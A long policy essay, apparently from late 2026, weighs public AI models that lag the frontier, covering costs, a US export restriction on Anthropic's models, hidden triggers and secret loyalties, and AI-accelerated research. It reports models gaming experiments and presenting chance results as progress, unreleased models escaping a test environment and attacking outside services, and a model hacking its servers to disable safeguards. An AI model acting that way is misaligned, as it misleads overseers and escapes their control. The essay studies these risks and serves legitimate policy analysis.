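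Military planners also have to consider what their opponents have. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, says that armed forces keep turning to the most capable models for drones, counter-drone defences and cyber security, and that these now decide who wins wars (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). This is a politician's judgement rather than a measured result, and much of an army's paperwork is no harder than a tax office's. But China's best models tend to be about eight months behind the American ones, so a public model a year behind the American models would trail China's too.

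Some companies pay a great deal for the best model. Garicano and Saa-Requejo put the price of Claude Opus 4.6 at $25 per million output tokens, compared with $1.15 for MiniMax M2.5, the most used Chinese model. The policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted by Willison (2026), writes that labs recover a significant part of a model's cost in the few months after its release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink. A public programme one year behind would miss those months, so it couldn't expect sales to cover its training costs.

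### The Fable 5 restriction

Amazon's findings soon became a diplomatic problem. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards that was available only to a few trusted partners, for cyber defence. On the evening of 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny both models to every foreign national, inside or outside the country, including the company's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

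Anthropic thought the findings too minor to justify the order, but it trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic agreed in exchange to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on protocols for future models. The commerce secretary said he could bring the restrictions back.

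Some limits remained. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported on 2 July that the administration was still keeping allies from the most powerful models. OpenAI had also limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request.

Losing access to Fable 5 probably did little practical damage, because it had been on sale for only three days and Anthropic's other models stayed available. Hospitals had hardly had time to depend on Fable 5, though a British member of parliament complained that they had suddenly lost access.

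The cut-off alarmed allies because it happened so casually. Before June, Leicht had described a cut-off as a "nuclear option", because it would ruin the exporting country's credibility and its companies' business. Then the US government imposed one over a domestic cyber security concern and, by Leicht's account, didn't seriously consider the effect on allies. If he is right, better diplomacy might not prevent a repeat, because the United States wasn't trying to get anything from its allies.

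The distrust may last much longer than the restriction. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, compares it to the distrust that followed Edward Snowden's revelations about American surveillance in 2013, when Kerry was acting commerce secretary. The Obama administration reformed its rules, but the EU's highest court still struck down two agreements on transferring data to the United States.

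In Europe, the restriction made plans to reduce dependence on American AI more urgent. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, called for the EU to pool its computing with countries such as Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, some European researchers wanted massive joint investment, while others thought Europe couldn't compete and should secure access through contracts and trade policy.

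### A shared model as competition and insurance

Garicano and Saa-Requejo proposed a shared open-weight model shortly before the restriction. They reason that a company can switch from one developer's model to another's by changing a setting, so no developer can charge much more than its model's advantage is worth. If a frontier model is worth $100 to a customer and the best free alternative is worth $70, the developer can charge at most $30. If the free model disappears and no rival replaces it, the developer can charge up to $100.

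By this reasoning, a public model lowers prices only if it is the best alternative. A model that lags by a year wouldn't be, because the free models from Moonshot and DeepSeek are better and already hold prices down. A reader of the essay objected that if models are becoming a cheap commodity, Europe should build businesses that use them instead of joining an unprofitable competition to make them. Garicano and Saa-Requejo agree that most of the value will come from using models. They want the shared model mainly in case the frontier labs' governments ration access or one supplier captures the market.

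That makes the model a form of insurance. A programme one year behind the frontier costs about $2.4 billion a year before anyone uses the model. If the chance of losing access to foreign models is 10% a year, then to break even the programme has to prevent $24 billion of damage each time that happens. For the EU, this is only a little over 0.1% of a year's economic output. But open-weight models that governments had already downloaded would keep working too, so that $24 billion has to be damage they would not have prevented.

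*Against Comparative Advantage* gives the best reasons not to rely on downloaded models. Chinese companies may stop publishing theirs, and a Chinese model might have a hidden trigger, which would be most dangerous in national security. American companies are unlikely to publish anything that competes with what they sell. Meta kept Muse Spark closed partly because the model had crossed the company's own safety thresholds. The paper therefore proposes national labs, backed by the state and domestic companies, that would try to improve on the best open models. Companies and security services could then use their private data to build specialised systems on top of the labs' models.

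The essay also treats access as a matter of degree. The United States could give an ally slower answers or lower usage limits, then trade better access for concessions elsewhere. The US treasury secretary reportedly told the Japanese government during a visit that selected Japanese banks would get access to Mythos. A country with a decent model of its own could more easily turn down a bad offer.

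The writer wants the fallback for areas where small differences in capability matter, but a lagging model does worst in those areas, which weakens the case. A lagging model would still be worth having if the only alternatives were a Chinese model or no model.

### Leicht's dilemma

Leicht argues that building a follower is the wrong strategy whatever the United States does. If the US keeps selling access to frontier models, other countries can import better models for less than it costs to build worse ones. If the US closes off access and those models prove decisive, "second place is no consolation". The follower may also fall further behind, because its developers can't learn from models they can't access. Leicht would support private followers where ordinary economic policy can encourage them, but he doesn't think a follower justifies a large public project.

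Importing AI answers is cheaper than producing them with a public programme that is one year behind the private frontier labs. The programme's budget covers 50 billion answers a year. If each answer takes 1,000 tokens, buying them all from Claude Opus 4.6 at its list price would cost $1.25 billion, plus a charge for processing the questions. The public programme would cost $2.9 billion and give worse answers.

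His argument about a closed frontier applies only to uses where the best model matters. A migration office that lost access to American models could still translate documents with a model a year behind them. Governments have many uses like that, and a programme that lagged behind the frontier would support them for as long as the closure lasted.

A cut-off may also be partial or short. The June restriction was both, and a public model would hardly have helped, because customers could go back to Claude Opus 4.8. But if the United States withdrew every American model for a month, hospitals and tax offices would need a replacement within days, and nobody can train a model that quickly. Leicht accepted this point before the Fable 5 restriction, when he suggested that European allies could keep a company like Mistral as a joint fallback.

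He recommends other protection against milder pressure. A country that fears price rises should make it easy to switch suppliers. Exporters might also slow service to foreign customers when chips are scarce, and a country can't stockpile AI as it can oil. To guard against slowdowns, it needs suppliers in several places and perhaps some chips of its own. A public model wouldn't help without chips to run it on.

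Leicht also warns that governments which have paid for a national model will be tempted to make people use it. He complains that French civil servants begin meetings by struggling with a poor domestic substitute for Zoom. If a government pushed its companies into using a worse model than their foreign rivals had, the lost business could easily exceed the cost of training the model. Politicians might also put off negotiating imports for years because they believed the national project was going well.

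The dilemma is therefore a strong argument against relying on a follower for most of a country's AI, but a weaker one against keeping a follower for emergencies. In most emergencies, though, a downloaded model would do the same job more cheaply.

### Whose interests a model serves

A government might still want its own model because it can't tell whether a better one has been secretly trained to serve someone else. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the researcher Carl Shulman explains that a developer can train a model to behave normally until it receives a particular code word. An army that bought such a model would have no reliable way to find the trigger, just as Russia and China can't find every flaw in Windows. Shulman considers a hidden trigger more dangerous than a saboteur at an aircraft maker, because governments may come to depend on AI throughout their administration and security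 forces.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* describes two other kinds of hidden objective. A model can have a general ideological bias, or a secret loyalty that leads it to promote someone's interests whenever it gets the chance, without any trigger.

Shulman suggests that a weaker model could help check a stronger one, because verifying an argument can be easier than finding it. Suppose a ministry asks an American model whether to sign a contract with the model's maker. The ministry's own model could check each source, repeat the calculations, and ask the American model the same question with the companies' names swapped. If the recommendation changed with the names, officials would have found a bias they couldn't have found by looking at the American model's weights.

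Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has tested a similar idea with software. Its researchers had GPT-4 write programs with hidden backdoors, then tried procedures for getting correct programs from it without letting a backdoor through. The procedures helped but weren't perfect. Shulman expects such checks to make up for only part of the difference between two models, and a checker two years behind may not be able to follow the stronger model's reasoning.

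A programme that wants a trustworthy checker has to give up some of the cheapest ways to build a model, such as starting from a Chinese company's weights or training on Claude's answers, because the new model may pick up a hidden bias along with the skills. It needs training data that outsiders can inspect, as Apertus and Olmo 3 have. Even inspectable data doesn't prove that a model is trustworthy, since people have deliberately put vulnerabilities into open-source software that anyone could read.

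Citizens may also distrust a model that their government controls. Shulman wants the training or auditing of such models to include people whom different political factions trust. Several countries could share one model built this way, which would cost each far less than building its own.

### What else the money would buy

The table compares three ways to provide 50 billion answers a year, again at 1,000 tokens each. The low figure for open-weight models uses MiniMax's price, and the high one uses the budget's one cent per answer.

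| Option | Yearly cost | If the United States cuts off its models |
|---|---|---|
| Public model one year behind | $2.9 billion | Keeps working |
| Leading American model | $1.25 billion | Stops |
| Another developer's open-weight model | $60–500 million | Keeps working, but may have no successor |

The options that keep working do so only if the country has access to chips that the United States can't switch off.

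Leicht wants governments to make imports more reliable by negotiating framework agreements with the main developers. These would cover the models that ministries use and set terms for private companies. OpenAI already makes deals with countries under the name Stargate, but most are limited in scope. An agreement can limit prices and reserve capacity, but a developer can't promise that its own government won't intervene. For national security, Leicht recommends pairing these agreements with secure data centres that the buyer controls.

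Computing power is useful whether or not access stays open. The $2.4 billion that a public model costs before anyone uses it would rent about 137,000 H100 chips for a year. These chips could run imported, open-weight or national models and give a country some protection if foreign suppliers ran short, but they wouldn't make it independent. Noetra, a Japanese project to develop models for robotics, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, and Brookings points out that this leaves it exposed to American jurisdiction. Still, the United States could stop a future shipment more easily than it could disable chips that Japan already owns.

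Open-weight models cost the least and already suit most uses where a lag does little harm. Brookings recommends keeping them as a fallback and adapting them wherever that is safe and cheap, instead of building a similar model "for symbolic reasons". A government could spend some of the savings testing them for hidden behaviour and helping its offices use them well.

None of these purchases gives a country a team that can train a large model. If the Chinese labs stopped publishing, a country without such a team would have to build one while its downloaded models went out of date. A small team on the scale of the Swiss one could maintain those skills by training models regularly, for much less than $2.9 billion a year.

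## When AI speeds up AI research, and a year's lag becomes a larger gap

A programme that stays one year behind the frontier faces a constant gap in capability only if the frontier moves at a steady pace. The pace may increase, because the frontier labs now use their own models to write code, run experiments and look for better training methods. A better model speeds up a lab's researchers, so the next model comes sooner and speeds them up again.

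Labs that lag behind the frontier have weaker AI models to help with their research. In METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a script for fine-tuning a model run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6, which was about four months older. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight. That is a large handicap for a four-month lag, although the result of this task is easy to check by timing the script, and models do best on tasks with easily checked results.

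A public programme whose own model is a year behind can still use a better one for its research, by paying for a frontier lab's coding agent or downloading an open-weight model that is three to ten months behind. Its handicap is the gap between the best assistant it can get and the one the labs use themselves. As long as the labs sell their best models, that gap is smaller than the programme's own lag.

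### The arithmetic of a faster frontier

With f at 2.4 and d at 3, a one-year lag is a 7.2-fold gap in effective compute. Suppose that all of d comes from better methods, and that AI makes these methods improve four times faster. The labs then make four years of improvements in one year, which multiplies their effective compute by 3⁴, or 81, instead of 3. The gap grows to 2.4 × 81, or about 194-fold.

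At the old pace, the labs would have needed log 194 / log 7.2 = 2.67 years to open a gap that size. A one-year lag after the speed-up is therefore equivalent to 32 months at the old pace, and a three-month lag to about eight months.

The table gives the gap for a one-year lag at three speeds, and the cost of the follower's final training run when a frontier run costs $1.5 billion:

| Pace of algorithmic progress | Yearly improvement in methods | Gap in effective compute | Equivalent lag at the old pace | Final run if the follower knows every method | Final run if it learns them a year late |
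|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old pace | 3× | 7× | 12 months | $210 million | $625 million |
| Twice as fast | 9× | 22× | 19 months | $69 million | $625 million |
| Four times as fast | 81× | 194× | 32 months | $8 million | $625 million |

A follower that learns the labs' methods a year late pays $625 million to match last year's frontier, however fast the labs progress, because its only saving is that last year's frontier run was smaller. At the fourfold pace, the cost falls to almost nothing only if the follower learns the methods with little delay. By the lag formula, each year of delay in learning them multiplies the cost by d, which is 81 at this pace. A three-month delay therefore triples the cost, as a full year's delay did before the speed-up. A programme that aimed to be six months behind but learned the methods a year late would need $8.7 billion for its final run, almost six times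 what the frontier lab paid.

The gap can also grow when the follower's lag in time stays the same. If the labs' pace of progress doubled each year, the gap for a programme that stayed exactly one year behind would grow from 7-fold to 22-fold and then to 194-fold. On Epoch AI's index, which has been rising by about 14 points a year, the programme would end up about 37 points behind instead of 14.

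The 194-fold figure is probably too high for a fourfold speed-up, because faster software research doesn't by itself make chip prices fall faster. If cheaper computing accounts for a factor of 1.4 in d, only the remaining factor of 2.1 speeds up. The gap is then about 71-fold, equivalent to 26 months at the old pace.

### How much of the research AI already does

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models rated the work, which is a reason for caution. The result also depends on how one divides research into tasks. Epoch AI has listed more than sixty research tasks, scored each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it, and acknowledged that it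 may have missed some entirely.

The engineering side of AI development is more automated than the research side. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* separates engineering, such as writing code and overseeing training runs, from research, which includes deciding what to try. Claude writes over 90% of the company's code, according to The Decoder. Its research judgement is improving too. Anthropic compared Claude's choice of the next step with the human researcher's at difficult moments in real research sessions. Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. In a separate AI safety project, Claude models recovered 97% of a performance gap, while two human researchers recovered 23% in a week.

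The models have done worse in tests by outsiders. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, gave Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 chip-hours each and asked them to invent a new post-training technique. They compared the results with SDPO, a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 15% of SDPO's gain, and Fable 5's brought no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, then reported that score as progress.

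Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, couldn't fully match the SDPO paper's results, even though they had probably seen the paper in training. Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out an idea remains difficult for AI even when the idea is known. So a government that hopes to have AI agents reproduce the labs' published methods would still need good researchers to check the work.

AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches a similar conclusion from two case studies. Agents took on the central question of an unpublished paper and did all the engineering without help, but its original authors rejected the results. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including the newest from Anthropic and OpenAI, on its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

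These results are consistent with each other if AI now does much of the research work but people still have to choose the questions and catch the mistakes. That division may not last, since Owen and Bye also found that recent models do far better than those from a year earlier.

### Whether progress has sped up

The best evidence comes from METR staff who spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. They looked at internal test results, computing use and staffing, and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before.

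Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. A one-year lag would equal about 23 months of progress at the earlier pace if growth is 1.9 times as fast, or about 17 months if it is 1.4 times as fast.

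METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Progress has also sped up before without much help from automated research. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. A speed-up from a new kind of training could fade once developers have used up the easy gains.

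Anthropic's safety policy defines acceleration as "dramatic" once AI has made overall progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. The company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*) thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the early-warning threshold by mid-July. According to FutureSearch, Google's documentation for Gemini 4 Argon lists the company's own thresholds for research automation as not reached.

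In July 2026, before METR finished its work, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of "pacing" automated AI development. They believed that their companies were close to fully automating AI research, that this would be dangerous, and that the world should have the option to slow it down.

IFP, a Washington think tank, assessed the letter and found evidence of rapid progress towards automation, but said much less is known about how far automation would speed up AI as a whole. Anthropic's tests showed a new, faster trend with its Mythos models, whereas Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speed-up as of August. IFP also thinks gains in mathematics and coding, where answers are easy to check, may not carry over to messier work. If so, a follower would fall behind much faster in programming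 than in, say, handling benefit claims.

Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect AI research to be fully automated by 2028. In a simple METR forecast cited by IFP, AI does over 99% of the tasks by 2032. A public programme that starts in 2027 might only be on its second model by 2028.

### Whether the acceleration can feed itself

Progress keeps accelerating on its own only if new ideas don't become too hard to find. Suppose a lab has a fixed number of chips and AI does all its research. Better methods double the efficiency of its models, so the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much research as the last, it takes 1.5/2, or 75%, as long. If the first doubling took eight months, the next would take six, then four and a half, and so on. However many doublings the lab completed before reaching some other limit, they would take less than 32 months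 in total. But if each doubling takes three times as much research as the last, it takes 1.5 times as long, and progress slows even though AI does all the work.

The chips also have to run the experiments, and someone has to pay for large tests however many ideas the AI researchers propose. If a research project spends half its time on coding and half waiting for experiments, instant coding can at most double the pace. O’Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, argues that faster engineers mostly shift the bottleneck to chips, power, clean data and checking results. Anthropic's figures are consistent with this view. Some staff reported informally that internal tools made researchers twelve times as productive, but the company's overall progress only doubled.

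People who take automation seriously disagree about how much faster researchers would have to work to double the overall pace of AI progress. Anthropic has estimated that it would take a productivity gain about ten times larger than the one it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that researchers working five times as fast would be enough. On either estimate, quadrupling the pace, as in the example, would take much larger productivity gains than doubling it.

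However, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) adds that METR saw no strong diminishing returns either. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year. In some economic models, automation could also compress many years of progress into months, according to METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*.

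The doubling at Anthropic is reasonably well supported for tasks with clear answers. A fourfold pace is a projection that depends on how much experiments slow the labs down, which is not yet known. A government deciding today how far behind the labs it can be should probably plan for the twofold pace and check whether its programme would still be worth having at a fourfold pace.

A shortage of computing power for experiments would slow the leaders, but it wouldn't help followers much, since they have even less and can run fewer experiments. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's AI data centre in Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2.

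### Models that stay inside the labs

A lab can use a new model for its own research months before releasing it, or never release it at all. Anthropic took up to 114 days between finishing Mythos and releasing Fable. If progress were four times faster, a delay of that length would hide about 15 months of progress at the old pace. IFP warns that automated research could widen the gap between the models labs use internally and those they sell. As an example of how capable internal models already are, it cites a July 2026 incident in which unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services.

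Followers can't distil a model they can't query, and they may not even find out what is possible. The RoseTTAFold team at least knew that DeepMind's approach worked. If a lab makes a similar advance and keeps it secret, its rivals have to pay for the failed experiments themselves.

The labs already treat this kind of knowledge as a commercial secret. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the information "could accelerate other AI developers". OpenAI recently published figures on how well its models predict text after pre-training, going back to GPT-3.5, and Anthropic responded with its own on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the exchange because labs rarely share such data. A follower can learn from these figures how quickly the leaders are improving, but not what methods they use.

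A lab that sells a model may still keep competitors from using it. OpenAI and Anthropic already limit the use of their models' outputs to build rival models, and a lab could go further by selling a model for ordinary software work but forbidding its use for AI research. A public programme would then have to rely on open-weight assistants, which might fall further behind if their developers could no longer learn from the frontier labs.

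OpenAI and Anthropic have each promised cloud companies hundreds of billions of dollars, though, and they need revenue from customers to pay for it, so they will probably keep selling very good models. The risk for a follower is that labs will keep their best AI research assistant for themselves, because a lab may earn more by using it to build the next model than by renting it out.

### Leaks, disclosure and slower leaders

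Some knowledge would still get out through gossip and hiring. But at the fourfold pace, someone who left a frontier lab six months ago would have missed a ninefold improvement in methods, so a programme would have to keep hiring to stay up to date. If AI agents find many small improvements, each recruit may know only a few of them.

A government could force the labs to disclose more. IFP wants Congress to require companies to disclose how they manage the risks of automated research, and to report serious incidents. That would help officials see an acceleration coming, but it wouldn't give a follower the labs' methods. IFP also wants the United States to extend its lead by tightening controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, protecting model weights from theft, and helping companies to stop distillation, all of which would make it harder for followers abroad to catch up. Germany or Canada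 can't order an American lab to share its methods, and the US government has good reasons not to.

Slowing the leaders would do more for a public programme. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that labs adopt common limits on their models' capability, and cross a limit only once they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. He would base the limits partly on how well a model predicts text after pre-training. Kaplan sees drawbacks in using that measure as a limit, and points out that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. A lab could therefore stay below such a limit and still use reinforcement learning to make its models much better at research.

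IFP's version of pacing is milder than a pause. Once research automation crossed a dangerous threshold, labs would move people and chips from automating research to safety work, serving customers or building applications. Progress might still be much faster than it is now. The Decoder reports that Anthropic also wants the world to have the option of a verifiable temporary pause.

If the leaders stopped for six months while a programme one year behind continued at the fourfold pace, its lag would halve and the gap in effective compute would shrink from 194-fold to 14-fold. The programme would need to know the leaders' methods to keep up that pace, and the leaders would be unlikely to agree to stop while others caught up. An agreement strict enough to hold would probably also bind public programmes.

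### Why a few months could matter

Carl Shulman told 80,000 Hours that he expects technological and economic change to speed up enormously once AI can automate its own improvement. He thinks having two years instead of two months at that stage for certain safety tasks could make an enormous difference, because a model might be able to hack the servers it runs on and disable its safeguards. He opposes voluntary pauses by companies today partly because they could use up the chance to pause later, when it would matter more. He sees a stronger case for binding international controls closer to that stage.

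A lead gives a company some time for such work, but the company may choose not to use it. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* argues that the first company to automate its research could gain a decisive advantage, which gives every lab a reason to take people out of the process. A public programme would add to that pressure if it were close behind the leaders, but would add very little if it were a year behind. This is a reason to lag that doesn't depend on cost.

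The holder of a large enough lead might also be able to make its position permanent. According to Shulman, a coup today needs soldiers and police officers who will obey, but if AI does their work, whoever controls the AI may not need anyone's consent. He says a society could also use AI to lock in its present values, so that later generations couldn't change them. He also mentions AI that undermines nuclear deterrence. A country that had this ability for only a few months could use it to impose terms that lasted much longer. IFP adds that a single company could gain great economic power, or an advantage in hacking and persuasion. It calls these risks speculative but plausible if automation greatly speeds up progress.

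A lagging public model would offer little protection against any of them. It might help officials check a stronger model's output, but that becomes harder as the gap grows, and 194-fold is a large gap. A middle power that fears such an outcome would probably gain more from having inspectors inside the labs. Anthropic plans to host outside evaluators from several organisations and give them the same kind of access to its systems and data that its own risk teams have.

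## When progress slows, and waiting no longer buys a discount

Waiting a year saves money because the frontier labs keep spending more on each training run and because a given capability keeps getting cheaper to reach. If either trend stops, waiting saves less.

If the labs hold their spending at $1.5 billion per frontier run, f is 1. With d still at 3, matching the frontier a year late costs a third of the frontier price, or $500 million, compared with $210 million when the labs' spending was growing. Under the earlier budget rules, the whole programme would cost about $4.9 billion a year instead of $2.9 billion.

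If chips and methods also stop improving, d falls to 1 and last year's model costs the full $1.5 billion. If methods stop improving but chips still improve 1.4-fold a year, the model costs 71% of that. A follower that learns the labs' methods a year late also pays 71%, even if those methods are still improving.

Once progress stops completely, the frontier stays where it is, so a follower that pays the full price can catch up with the leaders, even if it has to save for years first. A programme that could afford only $210 million a year for final runs could save for seven years and then match them.

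The model would also stay useful for much longer. If a programme spends five dollars on other R&D compute for every dollar on the final training run, matching a model with a $1.5 billion final run costs $9 billion. Spread over ten years of use, that is $900 million a year, less than the $1.26 billion that a programme one year behind a moving frontier would spend on the same items in its first year.

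### When more compute brings smaller gains

A follower could also catch up without matching the leaders' spending, if extra compute stops making much difference. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that this will happen. They measure models by training loss, which is lower the better a model predicts text, and assume that it depends on training compute C as follows:

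loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

No amount of compute removes the 1.7, because text is never fully predictable. Ten times as much compute removes about 30% of the rest, so each tenfold increase removes less than the last.

The paper compares a leader whose spending grows about 3.6-fold a year with a "meek" developer who always spends $1,000 on a run. Both start with the same budget, train on the same kind of data and benefit equally from better chips (1.4-fold a year) and better methods (2.8-fold). The gap in loss grows at first, then shrinks. In the notation used here, it is largest after this many years:

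t = ln[ln(f × d) / ln d] / (0.155 × ln f)

With the paper's values, t is 3.3 years, counted from when the follower could last afford a frontier model. The gap in loss is about 0.20 at that point and about 0.09 after ten years, although the leader by then spends over 300,000 times as much.

With f at 2.4 and d at 3, the turning point comes after 4.3 years. In late 2024, $210 million would have paid for a frontier run, so a programme that kept spending that much on each final run would start to catch up in loss around the beginning of 2029. This date is very sensitive to the exponent. In the paper, using an older estimate of 0.057 moves the turning point from 3.3 years to about ten.

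The choice of capability measure matters even more. Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen steadily as effective compute has multiplied. If that continues, a programme with a fixed budget will fall about six points further behind every year and never reach a turning point. This is because the index has no visible ceiling so far, whereas loss has a floor that every programme approaches.

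The real-world evidence is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues found that cheap models, priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens, had come much closer to the best models on MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge. But that result is about inference budgets. For training budgets, they had to use parameter count as a rough guide, and on that measure the gap looked constant or even growing.

A small difference in loss may also come with a large difference in ability. Few words in ordinary text depend on arithmetic, so a model can predict text almost perfectly and still be unable to add. In a contest, a slight advantage can decide who wins. Gundlach and colleagues also calculate that the leader stays ahead for longer on tasks that need several correct steps in a row. They are unsure whether their result holds for reinforcement learning, which can teach skills beyond imitating human text.

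The assumption that a follower shares the frontier labs' data and methods is probably the weakest part of the argument when applied to a public programme. Without the labs' private data, a follower may never reach the same loss, however much compute it has. The argument is more convincing for translating documents than for cyber defence.

### Whether the labs can keep increasing compute

Physical limits probably won't stop growth in the next few years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) considers continued exponential growth in compute, data and methods technically feasible until around 2030. Experts disagree about what happens after that, mainly because energy and high-quality data may run short.

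Money could become a limit sooner. Capital spending by the largest cloud companies has been growing about 70% a year, while their operating cash flow has been growing about 23%, according to Epoch AI estimates that The Next Web (2026) reported in July. At those rates, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Amazon's free cash flow had already fallen from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in a year.

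So far, lenders have filled the gap. Anthropic had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue when it announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, and Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt raised for it. Of this, $34.5 billion pays for Google's AI chips. Broadcom, which profits from their sale, promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Investors accepted 5.75% interest on most of the protected debt and wanted 8.5% on the rest. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit.

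The labs have also grown by taking a larger share of the world's chips, which can't continue indefinitely. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, they will use about 80% within five years. After that, quadrupling each year would require the whole industry to more than double its spending every year, starting from around $1 trillion. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

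Most forecasters expect another year of rapid growth and then a slowdown:

- The research firm TrendForce expects nine large American and Chinese companies to spend over $1.5 trillion in 2027, 60% more than in 2026, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.
- JPMorgan expects AI spending almost to double to $1.4 trillion in 2027, then nearly stop growing by early 2028. Capital Economics expects a fall of about 10% in 2028. Both forecasts appear in a Chinese-language article by Wen Xin (2026).
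- The investment bank UBS expects growth of 25% in 2027 and 6% in 2028, as Read reports in *Among AI crowd, some investors position for slower hyperscaler spending growth*.

Reports of analysts' consensus on hyperscaler capital spending differ for later years. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows spending flat at $1.1–1.2 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030, while Apollo's *Peak Growth in AI Capex May Be Behind Us* shows it rising to about $2 trillion by 2030. Even the higher figure implies only about 19% annual growth from 2026, far too slow to support an f of 2.4 for long.

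The cost of a frontier run could grow faster than total spending for a while, because the labs can still take a larger share of that spending. But if total spending stayed flat and OpenAI and Anthropic quadrupled their share, the cost could keep growing 2.4-fold a year for only about a year and a half. A programme that starts in 2027 should therefore expect f to fall while it works on its first few models.

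There is less reason to expect d to fall to 1. Flat spending still buys more computing each year as chips improve, and researchers can keep looking for better methods with the chips they have. Epoch AI also sees no reason to expect a "wall" if the growth of compute slows. A programme should plan for a plateau in which spending levels off and methods keep improving, so a one-year lag still saves about two-thirds of the cost of a run.

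### A memory shortage

The price of memory could keep d low even while the labs keep spending. Memory made up 63% of the cost of AI chip components at the end of 2025, up from 52% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. SK Hynix, the world's second-largest memory maker, expects a memory shortage to last until 2030, as Ganglani (2026) reports in *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*. Investors fear a glut instead, according to Wang (2026) in *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand*.

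Matsuoka's scenario for an industry shortage implies that a follower's discount would keep growing. He expects a frontier run to cost $18–38 billion by 2030, while the cost of reaching an earlier frontier's capability falls from $40 million in 2026 to about $5 million in 2030. A frontier run costs about 40 times as much as this cheaper alternative today and would cost 3,600 to 7,400 times as much by 2030.

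The $40 million covers further training and distillation on top of a free open-weight model, so it assumes that somebody keeps publishing good ones. The 40% yearly fall is also an assumption. Matsuoka discloses that he built the scenario with substantial help from Anthropic's Claude, and says its parameters are there for others to change.

He gives a crash a 25% chance. The planned data centres will pay for themselves only if demand for tokens roughly doubles every year for four years. In his downside case, companies economise on tokens, demand for computing peaks around 2028, and new memory factories open just as it starts to fall. The labs would then have to cut their spending, and f would drop. But chips would probably become cheap, which would help a government that still had money to buy them. Governments pay for computers out of taxes, so they don't need AI revenue to justify the purchase.

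### What could keep a leader ahead

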